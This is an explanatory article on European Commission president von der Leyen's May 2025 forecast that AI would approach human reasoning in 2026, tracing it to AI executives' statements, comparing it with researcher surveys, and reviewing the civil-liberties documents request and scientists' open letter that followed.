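# Political leaders who repeated AI developers' forecasts of human-level AI, and the scientists who objected

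## What AI company chiefs forecast, and what other researchers expected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Since 2023, several senior politicians have told the public that AGI is close or that AI will soon improve itself, and some of them took the forecast from executives of the companies building it. In the best-documented case, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning "already next year". A civil-liberties group asked the Commission for the basis for her statement. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission named three company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and one academic, Yoshua Bengio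 of the Université de Montréal. Scientists then objected in an open letter.

Whether the scientists were right to object depends partly on how good the forecast was and partly on whether the three executives had made it. The executives' statements are public, as are several broader surveys of AI researchers on much the same question.

### What the words mean

In this field a *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. People tend to remember the year and forget the level, which is a problem because people use "AGI" to mean different levels.

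TIME reported that OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) quotes him as requiring all the cognitive capabilities that people have, "and I mean all", up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The system would have to come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, not just solve hard equations or settle other people's conjectures.

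Two forecasters could agree about everything AI will be able to do in each coming year, give dates for AGI many years apart, and both be right, because they define AGI differently. Suppose a system kept accounts, wrote software and drafted contracts better than most professionals, but had never had an original scientific idea. If such tasks made up most paid work, the system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not Hassabis's. OpenAI's definition is more demanding in another respect, since paid work, read literally, includes nursing and plumbing, which a list of cognitive capabilities leaves out. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) avoids this problem by limiting its definition to economically useful *cognitive* work.

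*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Journalists also use the word loosely, and their definitions differ widely. In *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, Combs (2025) uses it to mean reasoning skills that would surpass those of humans, while Kahn defines it as AI smarter than all humans combined.

*Recursive self-improvement*, in the strict sense, means AI systems building more capable successors without human involvement. People sometimes also use the phrase for something weaker, such as an engineer using an AI model to write some of the code for the next model.

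### The executives' own words

In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on his personal website about the good that AI might do. He wrote that what he calls "powerful AI" could come "as early as 2026", and in the same sentence that there were ways it could take "much longer". He set the question of timing aside, saying it could fill a separate essay. Instead he assumed that powerful AI would arrive reasonably soon, with 2026 as the earliest date, and wrote about the five to ten years after that. He warned readers that everything he was saying could easily be wrong.

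Amodei described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision, asking for clarification when necessary. It would have no body, but it could direct laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei avoided the term AGI because he found it imprecise and loaded with science-fiction baggage and hype. His description is closer to superintelligence than to a machine that only matches people. He thought powerful AI would probably help to create still more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because the speed of experiments and other limits besides intelligence would become the main constraints.

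He repeated the timing in January 2025, in a post about the Chinese developer DeepSeek and American export controls. Lockwood, who keeps notes on AI forecasts on a personal website, records this version as 2026 to 2027 and treats it as effectively the same forecast as the one in the October essay. The two seem to differ, because "as early as 2026" gives only an earliest date, while a two-year range also gives a latest one. The January statement is therefore better support for a politician who said "2026" than the October essay is.

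In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though he again said it could be considerably further out. Fortune (2026) reported this as "as soon as the next one to two years". His earliest date had slipped by about a year in fifteen months. This is consistent with his original statement, which allowed for delay, but anyone who had planned around the earliest date would have had to revise their plans.

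In January 2025 Altman wrote on his personal blog that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI" as the company had traditionally understood the term, which presumably means OpenAI's economic definition rather than anything like Hassabis's. This is his best-known statement on AGI, and it gives no date for it. A longer extract in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI thinks it knows how to build artificial general intelligence* includes his view that in 2025 the first AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) may join the workforce and change what companies produce. He had earlier told Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that "we basically know what to go do". According to Lockwood's notes, OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years.

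Altman's post gave no year for AGI. A company can be confident that it knows how to build AGI without knowing when it will finish, because it may be short of chips, electricity or money, or wrong about how much work remains.

On 1 March 2024, in a public question-and-answer session at an economic forum at Stanford University, somebody asked Huang how long it would take to build computers that think like humans. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (2024) summed up his reply by saying that AGI could, "by some definitions", arrive in as little as five years. In the version of the Reuters story that Business Day (2024) carried, Huang began by saying that the answer depends on how one defines the goal. He then chose a definition that makes the question easy to answer. If the computer industry were given a list of every test one can think of, he said, "I'm guessing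 in five years we'll do well on every single one". SIEPR's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, the host institute's account, reports him saying that he wasn't sure whether AI would be able to mimic the human mind, and that people would first have to agree on what counts as success.

Huang's forecast for 2029 was about exams, and he described it as a guess. A system can pass the bar exam without being able to run a law practice, and Huang seems to have understood this as clearly as his critics do.

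Of these statements, only Amodei's mention 2026. They describe a much more capable machine than one "approaching human reasoning", which is awkward for the critics. A machine smarter than Nobel laureates would surely have approached human reasoning first, so if Amodei's threshold were likely to be reached in 2026, the lower one would be even more likely. But Amodei did not call a 2026 arrival "likely" in his October essay, and neither did Altman or Huang in their statements.

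### How far their interest discredits them

All three men gain if people believe that very capable AI is near. Anthropic and OpenAI build the most capable models, and they need customers and investors to pay for models that do not exist yet. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and gains whichever developer wins. According to SIEPR, its share of the AI chip market was estimated at more than 80%, and its market value had just reached $2 trillion when Huang spoke. Amodei himself wrote that AI companies that dwell on the benefits of their product can come off like propagandists, and that he thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book".

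A forecaster's stake in a forecast is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. Negele and colleagues, reviewing the evidence for European policymakers, note that company leaders had increasingly suggested AGI within roughly two to five years, and that selection and incentives heavily affect such estimates. They also point out that these leaders see the next models before anyone else and were comparatively accurate about earlier jumps in capability. Todd's review of forecasts, which they draw on, concludes that the executives are probably too optimistic, but perhaps by several years rather than decades.

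Some company chiefs gave later dates than Amodei, which is another reason to doubt that commercial interest fully explains the forecasts. Hassabis, who also runs a developer, told the Davos meeting in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He put AGI five to ten years away, with a 50% chance within the decade, and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs, such as learning continuously or from a few examples. Lockwood's notes also record that the head of Baidu, a Chinese developer, put AGI more than ten years away. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said at Davos that large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never reach humanlike intelligence. By then he had left Meta to found a company that is pursuing a different method.

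### What researchers expected

Surveys put the question to hundreds or thousands of people, few of whom have as much at stake in the answer as a chief executive. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the group's 2016 survey, which was sent to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The central question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

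The words "every task" and "more cheaply" make this definition stricter than most definitions of AGI. A machine that matched people at everything but cost twice as much would not meet it.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the exercise in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, so that F_i(t) is the probability that person i gives to the milestone by year t, and then averaged the curves:

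F(t) = (1/n) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)]

The headline date is the year in which the average forecast, F(t), reaches 50%. Few respondents may actually expect that date. If half of a group were sure of the 2030s and half were sure of the next century, the average would pass 50% somewhere between the two. Individual respondents' curves varied very widely in 2023.

| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
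|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, late 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | Every or almost every task that people can now do | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors from two conferences | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,714 researchers | As in 2016 | 2047 |
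| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 774 researchers | Every *occupation*, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, published September 2026 | AI researchers | Human-level AI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The surveys of 2016 and 2019 are the closest in time to the negotiation of the EU's current budget, when, as von der Leyen recalled it, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. Researchers at that time gave, if anything, slightly later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also tracked a small group who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could easily be chance. Earlier polls disagreed more. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) lists one with a median of 2040, in which groups already working on AGI gave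 the shortest timelines, and another from 1972, in which most of the audience at a London lecture series expected to wait 50 years or more. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think it achievable, so a poll's result depends partly on who is asked.

In the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of human-level AI was thirteen years closer than in the 2022 survey. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. AI Impacts' 2026 survey brought it forward by another five years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and practised forecasters, got a later date, 2050, from its panel, but that date assumes AGI will arrive this century. Without that assumption the date would be even later, because the forecast would also have to include the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

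In 2023, researchers put the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people at 2047, but the automation of all jobs at 2116. The 69-year gap is puzzling because every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Gaps of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after others on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have reminded people how much they involve. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, although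 the wording told them not to.

A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. For the same milestone, high-level machine intelligence, the first wording put the 50% date 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues cannot say which wording is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the well-known 2047 date combines both. People with settled views would be unlikely to give such different answers to the two wordings. More likely, many respondents had no settled view and formed one on the spot, using the numbers in the question.

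That is a reason for critics of the executives to be careful too. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are experts in building AI, not in forecasting it, and Negele and colleagues observe that near-term progress has repeatedly surprised these researchers. Forecasts made by other methods differ from one another just as much. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed the published forecasts for "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Formal models, weighted together, gave it about an 8% chance by 2030, while the judgements of individuals and forecasting communities gave about 25%. In 2020 the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus put AGI, under a definition that includes robotics, about 50 years away. By late 2024 the median was 2031. After reviewing this evidence, Negele and colleagues settled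 on 2030 to 2040 as a plausible window, possibly earlier.

The surveys show how far a forecast of 2026 lay from ordinary expert opinion in May 2025. The latest large survey at that time gave high-level machine intelligence, a much stronger thing than human reasoning, a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. A politician could have accurately cited it to tell the public that such AI had perhaps a one in ten chance of arriving within about two years, which would have been a striking claim but a far less confident one than "we expect".

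### Four questions for a repeated forecast

The same four questions apply to every politician who repeats such a forecast. The first is which capability the politician said AI would or could reach, by what year, and how confidently. "Human reasoning", AGI and self-improving AI are different capabilities, and "could" is a weaker claim than "will".

It also matters what source, if any, the politician cited and whether it contains the claim. Altman's blog post, for example, gives no year for AGI.

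The third question is which hedge or definition was lost when the forecast was repeated. This can happen within days and without a politician's involvement. In October 2024, Fast Company (2024) reported that "strong AI", its name for what Amodei calls powerful AI, could arrive as early as 2026, in a sentence that omitted his caveat that it could take "much longer". It also introduced the subject of his essay as superintelligence. In Lockwood's notes, Amodei's "could" became "expects". These changes were avoidable, since The Decoder kept the hedge in its headline, *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*.

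The last question is whether anyone independent had checked the claim. Nobody can verify a future date, but outsiders can test what current systems do and how fast they are improving. Amodei's January 2026 essay cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half of the time at tasks that take a person about four hours. This is independent evidence about a trend, but predicting a "country of geniuses" from it still requires extrapolation. A politician who repeats only the prediction gives the public no way to judge it.

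## Von der Leyen's speech of May 2025 and the sources behind it

Von der Leyen made her forecast on 20 May 2025 in a speech at the Commission's annual budget conference, which was about the EU's next seven-year budget, for 2028 to 2034. *The Annual EU Budget Conference 2025, ‘From local action to global influence’* (PubAffairs Bruxelles, 2025) announced a keynote from the president and discussions of regional needs, competitiveness, EU borrowing and new sources of revenue. The Commission published her text as SPEECH/25/1284, marked "check against delivery", so she may have departed from it slightly when she spoke.

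The EU's current budget, which governments negotiated in 2019 and 2020, is worth about €1.2 trillion and runs from 2021 to 2027. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen said it was "designed for a world which no longer exists". She said about 90% of the money had a fixed purpose from the start and less than 4% was flexible. That is under €50 billion, for a period in which the EU had faced a pandemic, an energy crisis and a full-scale war in Ukraine. She wanted the next budget to be simpler, more coherent and above all more flexible, with new revenue to help pay for it.

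AI was her first example of something that the planners of such a budget cannot foresee. When governments were negotiating the current one, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She went on, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She added that nobody could determine today where innovation would have led by the end of the next budget. Her second example was storms, floods and heatwaves. She mentioned AI only once more, in a list of sectors that a new competitiveness fund would support.

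Von der Leyen's case for a flexible budget did not need the 2026 forecast. If opinion about AI changed greatly between 2019 and 2025, a budget that fixes nine-tenths of its spending in advance will probably be wrong about AI, whether or not AI approaches human reasoning in 2026. The forecast also fits her argument a little awkwardly, because she used the failure of one estimate to show that nobody can say where the technology is going, then gave a new estimate without expressing any doubt. Her case would have been at least as strong if she had said that estimates had fallen sharply and might well be wrong again.

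### What the two sentences claim

The phrase "approach human reasoning" is vague. "Approach" sets no threshold, since a system can approach a level while remaining well below it. "Human reasoning" could mean either the results people get by reasoning or the way they get them.

If von der Leyen meant only that AI would roughly match people on reasoning problems, such as hard exam questions, then 2026 was a sensible date, or even a late one. By the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues could already cite gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and superhuman scores on PhD-level science tests. But her first sentence would then be wrong, because researchers had expected AI to handle some such problems before 2050. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the same researchers who put the automation of every task at 2061 expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026.

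If she instead meant something close to AGI, "around 2050" fairly describes what people thought in 2019, but 2026 is far earlier than most researchers expected when she spoke. It is hard to find one meaning that makes both of her sentences accurate. If she meant that AI would reason in the way that people do, she was making a claim about how the systems work internally, which the surveys did not cover.

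The year 2050 is acceptable as a round number in a speech. It falls towards the early end of the estimates current during the negotiations.

The 2050 date still roughly matched researchers' forecasts in May 2025, when the latest large survey gave 2047. Researchers had brought their date forward by about thirteen years since the negotiations, far less than the 24 years between von der Leyen's two dates. Her 24-year jump comes from comparing a figure that resembles the midpoint of many researchers' forecasts (2050) with one that resembles the earliest date given by the head of one company (2026).

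It is also unclear whom von der Leyen meant by "we". In the first sentence, she could have meant the Commission, the governments that negotiated the budget, or informed people in general. If the Commission had a view in 2019 about when AI would approach human reasoning, an official should have written it down, but press accounts of the Commission's later disclosure mention no such document. In the second sentence, "we expect" is more committal, and listeners will take it as the Commission's view because its president said it at the Commission's own conference.

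Von der Leyen had been more careful in 2023. In her State of the Union speech that September, she repeated a warning about the risk of extinction from AI but attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (ANSA, 2023). At the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, she said, "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason" (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). She noted that some people said five years and others disagreed.

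By February 2025, von der Leyen was giving a much closer date but still attributing the forecast to others. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she said in Paris (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). The wording of her budget speech about three months later is so similar that its drafter may simply have reused the Paris sentence. The date hardly changed, but "some expect" became "we expect", which turned a report of other people's opinions into a forecast by the Commission.

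The Paris version would have been hard to dispute because some people did expect it, and a listener could have asked who they were.

### The request for documents

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group, filed an access-to-documents request under EU law. According to L'Indipendente, the group wanted to know what data lay behind the president's statement and, by extension, behind EU decisions that relied on the same expectation.

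The Commission took about three months to answer. L'Indipendente reports that the Commission said it based its estimate on the "professional knowledge" of its services and an analysis of the scientific literature. The first presumably means the knowledge of its own officials, although the Italian wording could also describe outsiders who know those services well. The Commission also supplied names, and Combs adds that it eventually provided the sources with quotations from them.

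Neither ground is much help in checking the claim. Officials may know a great deal about AI, but outsiders cannot examine what officials have not written down, and a documents request cannot produce it. The literature includes the AI Impacts surveys, which were available to cite, but L'Indipendente's account of the reply mentions only the three executives and Bengio.

Other accounts of the reply leave Bengio out. In November 2025 a group of scientists wrote to von der Leyen asking her to retract the statement. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reproduces part of their letter, in which they wrote that they understood "from Commission disclosure" that she had relied on statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman, which they called marketing. Combs, who reported on the letter, gives the same three names. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, likewise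 write that the Commission relies on the views of American technology executives. Kris Shrishak works for the ICCL and received the Commission's reply, so he could see whom it named.

L'Indipendente is probably right that there were four names. Its article links to the reply and is thoroughly hostile to the Commission, so the newspaper had no motive to add a respected academic to the list. The scientists' shorter list does not contradict this, because they did not write that the Commission had cited *only* the three executives. They were complaining about commercial influence, and those three names supported the complaint.

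The omission matters because Bengio weakens that complaint. He is a university professor and Turing Award winner who does not run a company that sells AI models or chips. He also led the International AI Safety Report, which draws on experts nominated by 30 governments, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. If the Commission had relied on him for the date, it would have had at least one source without an obvious financial stake, and critics would have had to address his reasons.

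Citing him may not strengthen the Commission's case, though. L'Indipendente does not report which of his statements the Commission cited, or whether it contained a date. Negele and colleagues give his 2025 work as an example of experts shying away from the term AGI, which makes it a little less likely that he had offered a year for its arrival. He could have said that AI is advancing quickly and that governments should prepare without predicting that it would approach human reasoning in 2026. The scientists should still have mentioned him.

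On 14 November 2025 the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to RTÉ, the group claimed that at least one link in the Commission's reply had been generated with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. L'Indipendente describes the link as pointing to an address associated with ChatGPT. The ICCL argued that the Commission had a duty to give accurate information and should disclose any use of such tools, even where staff had checked the output. It also said that the Commission might have broken its own guidelines, which tell staff not to put AI-generated content into official communications.

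A link of this kind shows little about who wrote the reply. Most likely, an official asked ChatGPT for sources, opened one and copied the address. The source itself may have been perfectly good. But the link does raise the question of when the Commission found its sources. The ICCL was asking what the statement had rested on in May. If an official looked for supporting quotations only after the request arrived, the list shows what somebody could find to defend the sentence, and what persuaded the speechwriter is still unknown. The link cannot settle this, since a speechwriter might have used ChatGPT in May as well. However, the Paris speech shows that the forecast was circulating in von der Leyen's office by February 2025, before anyone had to justify it.

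### The claim beside its sources

Press accounts of the reply name the three executives but omit the passages the Commission quoted. The executives' best-known statements from before the speech are public, however, and can be compared with von der Leyen's.

| Speaker and date | What AI would do | When | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, March 2024 | Do well on every test that people can list | Within five years, so by 2029 | A guess, and dependent on the definition |
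| Amodei, October 2024 | Outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | 2026 at the earliest | Could take "much longer" |
| Altman, January 2025 | Meet OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI | No year | "Confident" only of knowing how to build it |
| Amodei, January 2025 | As in October 2024 | 2026 to 2027 | A range of two years |
| Von der Leyen, February 2025 | "Approach human reasoning" | Within a year | "Some expect" |
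| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | "Approach human reasoning" | 2026 | None |

The year in von der Leyen's speech can only have come from Amodei. A questioner at Stanford asked Huang about almost exactly the subject of her sentence, but he avoided the question and offered a guess about tests instead. If the Commission cited this exchange in support of "human reasoning", it used his answer to an easier question as evidence on a harder one.

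Changing Amodei's "as early as" to "we expect" overstates his confidence, because an earliest date can be much earlier than an expected date. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' 10% and 50% dates were twenty years apart, so the change in wording may shift the forecast by that much even though the year stays the same. Amodei's January 2025 post supports von der Leyen's statement better, though half of its range falls after the year she named. The timing in his October essay was only an assumption, which is a poor basis for an official forecast, however well informed he is.

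Von der Leyen softened one part of Amodei's forecast, speaking only of AI approaching human reasoning where he had spoken of it surpassing the best experts. A careful official might have inferred her weaker forecast from his stronger one, and the Commission's "professional knowledge" may have consisted of this inference. But the inference depends almost entirely on trusting Amodei, and she did not name him at the budget conference.

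There was also real progress behind the claim, independent of what any executive said. Negele and colleagues recall that in 2020, while the EU was still settling its budget, OpenAI's GPT-3 struggled to rhyme or multiply three-digit numbers. A comparison with the systems of May 2025 shows that AI had advanced further than most people had planned for. That comparison would have supported von der Leyen's argument about rigid budgets better than a date did.

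### How people read the speech, and what she has said since

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, called von der Leyen's statement remarkable for such a senior official and took it as a sign that the range of respectable opinion on AI policy had shifted. A commenter there found the phrase "approaching human level" reasonable, and thought she was moving towards shorter timelines in general because of what experts were saying, rather than making her own prediction.

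The rest of the speech gives this reading some support. If von der Leyen had firmly expected machines to reason like people within nineteen months, before the next budget began, she would surely have said more about it. Instead, she went on to farm policy, regional partnerships and the cost of filling in grant applications. She seems to have wanted a vivid example of rapid change.

In November 2025 the Commission offered much the same defence. A spokesperson quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* said that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The surveys support that weaker claim, but von der Leyen made a stronger one in May. The sympathetic reading may well be right about what she had in mind, but the public had only her words to go on. "Now we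 expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction of a specific event in a specific year, and an audience of budget specialists could hardly have been expected to hear it as a general remark about trends.

Her critics sometimes made her claim stronger than it was, much as her own sentence had strengthened Amodei's. L'Indipendente's Italian version says AI will *reach* human reasoning, where she had said "approach", and that the Commission *estimated* 2050, where she had said "we thought". The headline on Combs's article refers to her comments on superintelligence, a word that does not appear in the speech. The LessWrong title describes her as expecting human-level AI.

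Von der Leyen repeated the argument about flexibility two months after the conference, when the Commission proposed its €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she called the budget "more flexible" and said it put more money into the EU's capacity to respond. The theme of her State of the Union speech that September was independence. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge* quotes her as saying that "a European AI is crucial for our independence".

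In June 2026 she met Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian, just after American authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. The Commission now had the problem of getting access to an existing model, whereas a year earlier it had needed Amodei's opinion about future ones. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*, she told the leaders and executives at the summit that Europe and the United States needed to be strong partners in AI, and that it was in their mutual interest for people and companies to be able to use the best models safely. In August, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026), she urged European businesses to make great strides in AI to make up for the continent's loss of economic power.

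None of these reported remarks names a year. The closest to a forecast is a post on X after the Evian meeting. According to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*, she wrote that AI was developing exponentially. Taken literally, this is a claim about the past that could be checked by seeing whether some measure, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, has multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. An exam score would be unsuitable because it cannot rise above 100%. But people often use "exponentially" to mean "very fast", and she may have meant only that.

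## The scientists' letter of November 2025 and the replies to it

On 10 November 2025, the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists from Europe, the United Kingdom and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement about human reasoning. The regulatory news service MLex reported that count in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later Shrishak and Birhane, who had both signed, put the number at more than 200.

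According to RTÉ, the signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, diligently evaluate companies' marketing claims about AI, and seek impartial scientific evidence. They called her statement "AI hype", the critics' term for claims about AI that go beyond the evidence and serve those who make them.

Combs attributes the letter to the ICCL alone, while MLex and RTÉ describe scientists writing to the president. The ICCL probably organised the letter, since it had obtained the Commission's list of sources and has Shrishak as a senior fellow, but most of the signatories were academics.

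The letter also gave a sentence from a six-month-old speech far more publicity than the speech itself had. *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem* (Walsh, 2025), a column supporting the signatories, mistakenly dated the speech to the week before.

### Who signed

The signatories called themselves "experts in artificial intelligence (AI) and its societal impacts". CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, lists their fields as cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology in *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. They included two members of the United Nations' high-level advisory body on AI, according to a news excerpt posted by saubeidl in *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*.

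On the discussion site Hacker News, a user called Lapra posted a partial list with job titles. It includes Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, who build computational models of the mind; Dagmar Monett, who directs a computer science department; Alex Hanna, research director of the institute DAIR; and several people who teach AI or machine learning.

Lapra was answering users who had picked out signatories from the humanities and social sciences. One of them, topynate, then also objected to two of the AI specialists, Guest and Birhane, because they had co-written a paper on "decolonising" the computational sciences. The same user conceded that signatories with such associations were probably not an absolute majority. Another user thought that professors of history or English might judge a chatbot's writing better than a computer scientist could.

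These objections are weak. A forecast that AI will approach human reasoning is partly a claim about human reasoning, which cognitive scientists study and most AI engineers do not. A sociologist has no special insight into the date, but can still ask whether the Commission had evidence for it. Guest's and Birhane's views on decolonisation are irrelevant to whether the Commission had that evidence.

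The number of signatures is weak evidence. Nobody counted the people who read the letter and declined to sign, so 200 names cannot show what share of AI researchers objected. The surveys described earlier are a better measure, and they support the signatories on one narrow point, that most researchers expected human-level AI much later than 2026.

Critics of the letter were harder to find than supporters, and most wrote under pseudonyms. No AI researcher appears to have published a rebuttal under their own name. The most useful defence of von der Leyen is the forum comment that she was adjusting to shorter timelines in general. A reader could accept that and still agree with the signatories about her sources.

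### The argument from interest

The signatories complained mainly about Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose claims about superintelligence and AGI they called "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". Two months before the speech, Barfield (2025) had reported for the news agency AFP, in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, that many researchers saw such claims as marketing spin, so the Commission could have known that the sources were contested.

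How much should a listener discount a forecast because the forecaster profits from it? A small calculation with invented numbers helps. Suppose that before hearing from anyone, a listener gives a 10% chance that human-level AI is coming soon. An executive would announce that it is coming soon with probability 0.95 if that were true. If it were false, the executive would still announce it with probability 0.70, because the announcement attracts investors either way. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is true once the listener has heard the announcement:

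P(true, given the announcement) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.725 ≈ 0.13

The same calculation can be done with 1,000 imaginary cases. Human-level AI is coming soon in 100 of them, and the executive says so in 95. It is not coming soon in the other 900, but the executive says it is in 630. The listener therefore hears 725 announcements, of which 95, or about 13%, are right. Hearing the announcement raises the listener's belief that human-level AI is coming soon by only about three percentage points, from 10% to 13%.

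If the same announcement came from someone with nothing to sell, who would have only a one in ten chance of making it if it were false, the listener's belief would rise from 10% to about 51%, with the other numbers unchanged. The difference from the executive's case comes entirely from how likely each speaker is to make the announcement if it is false.

This justifies much of the complaint, but it also shows the argument's limits. If an executive would say "soon" equally often whether or not it was true, the announcement would carry no information and the listener would stay at 10%. The listener would have a reason to go below 10% only if executives said it more often when it was false than when it was true, and nobody has argued that. So a financial interest can make a forecast uninformative without making it evidence for the opposite view. Walsh makes this distinction more carefully than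 the signatories did, writing that what industry figures tell politicians "may be true, it may not", but is certainly partial.

An executive's statement deserves much more attention when it is the opposite of what would help sales. With the same invented numbers, an executive who declined to say "soon" would lower the listener's belief from 10% to about 2%. Huang's insistence that the answer depended on the definition, and his doubt that AI could mimic the human mind, were therefore more informative than his guess about exams, and anyone quoting him should have included them.

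Citing three executives instead of one adds less evidence than it seems to. If each had reached his view independently, their three announcements would raise a listener's estimate from 10% to about 22%. But all three men gain from the same belief, so their errors probably run in the same direction, and the correct estimate would lie somewhere between 13%, the figure for one announcement, and 22%.

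The calculation depends heavily on the figure of 0.70, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks company executives rarely make such claims without good private evidence would choose a lower figure and end up much closer to the executives' view. Negele and colleagues noted that the executives had a comparatively good record on earlier jumps in capability, which is a reason to lower the figure somewhat.

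The signatories have interests too. Lapra remarked, possibly sarcastically, that the AI specialists on the list stood to benefit from AI hype. Taken literally, the remark is partly true, since excitement about AI presumably brings students and grants to AI departments. These specialists were therefore arguing against their own interest, which makes their objection stronger evidence. Other signatories had long-standing positions to defend. *Open Letter: Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, also by Guest and van Rooij, describes AI models as "by construction" unconcerned with truth. Suppose a committed critic would sign a protest with probability 0.95 if von der Leyen's forecast were wrong and 0.70 if it were right. The signature would then lower a listener's belief in the forecast from 10% to about 8%, as small a change as the executive's announcement produced.

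All of this applies only when the listener has just someone's word to rely on. If an executive publishes a measurement that outsiders can repeat, they can judge it regardless of who published it. That is why the argument from interest is stronger against the Commission than against the executives. Altman is entitled to write optimistically about his own company on his own blog, but a public institution that cites such optimism needs other support for it. The Commission's reply to the ICCL offered little that anyone could check.

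### Scientists with nothing to sell

The idea that very capable AI will arrive soon is harder for the signatories to dismiss as advertising because some prominent academics, as well as company chiefs, take it seriously. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, signed a petition for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, organised the petition. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes Russell as saying that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a "proposal to require adequate safety measures".

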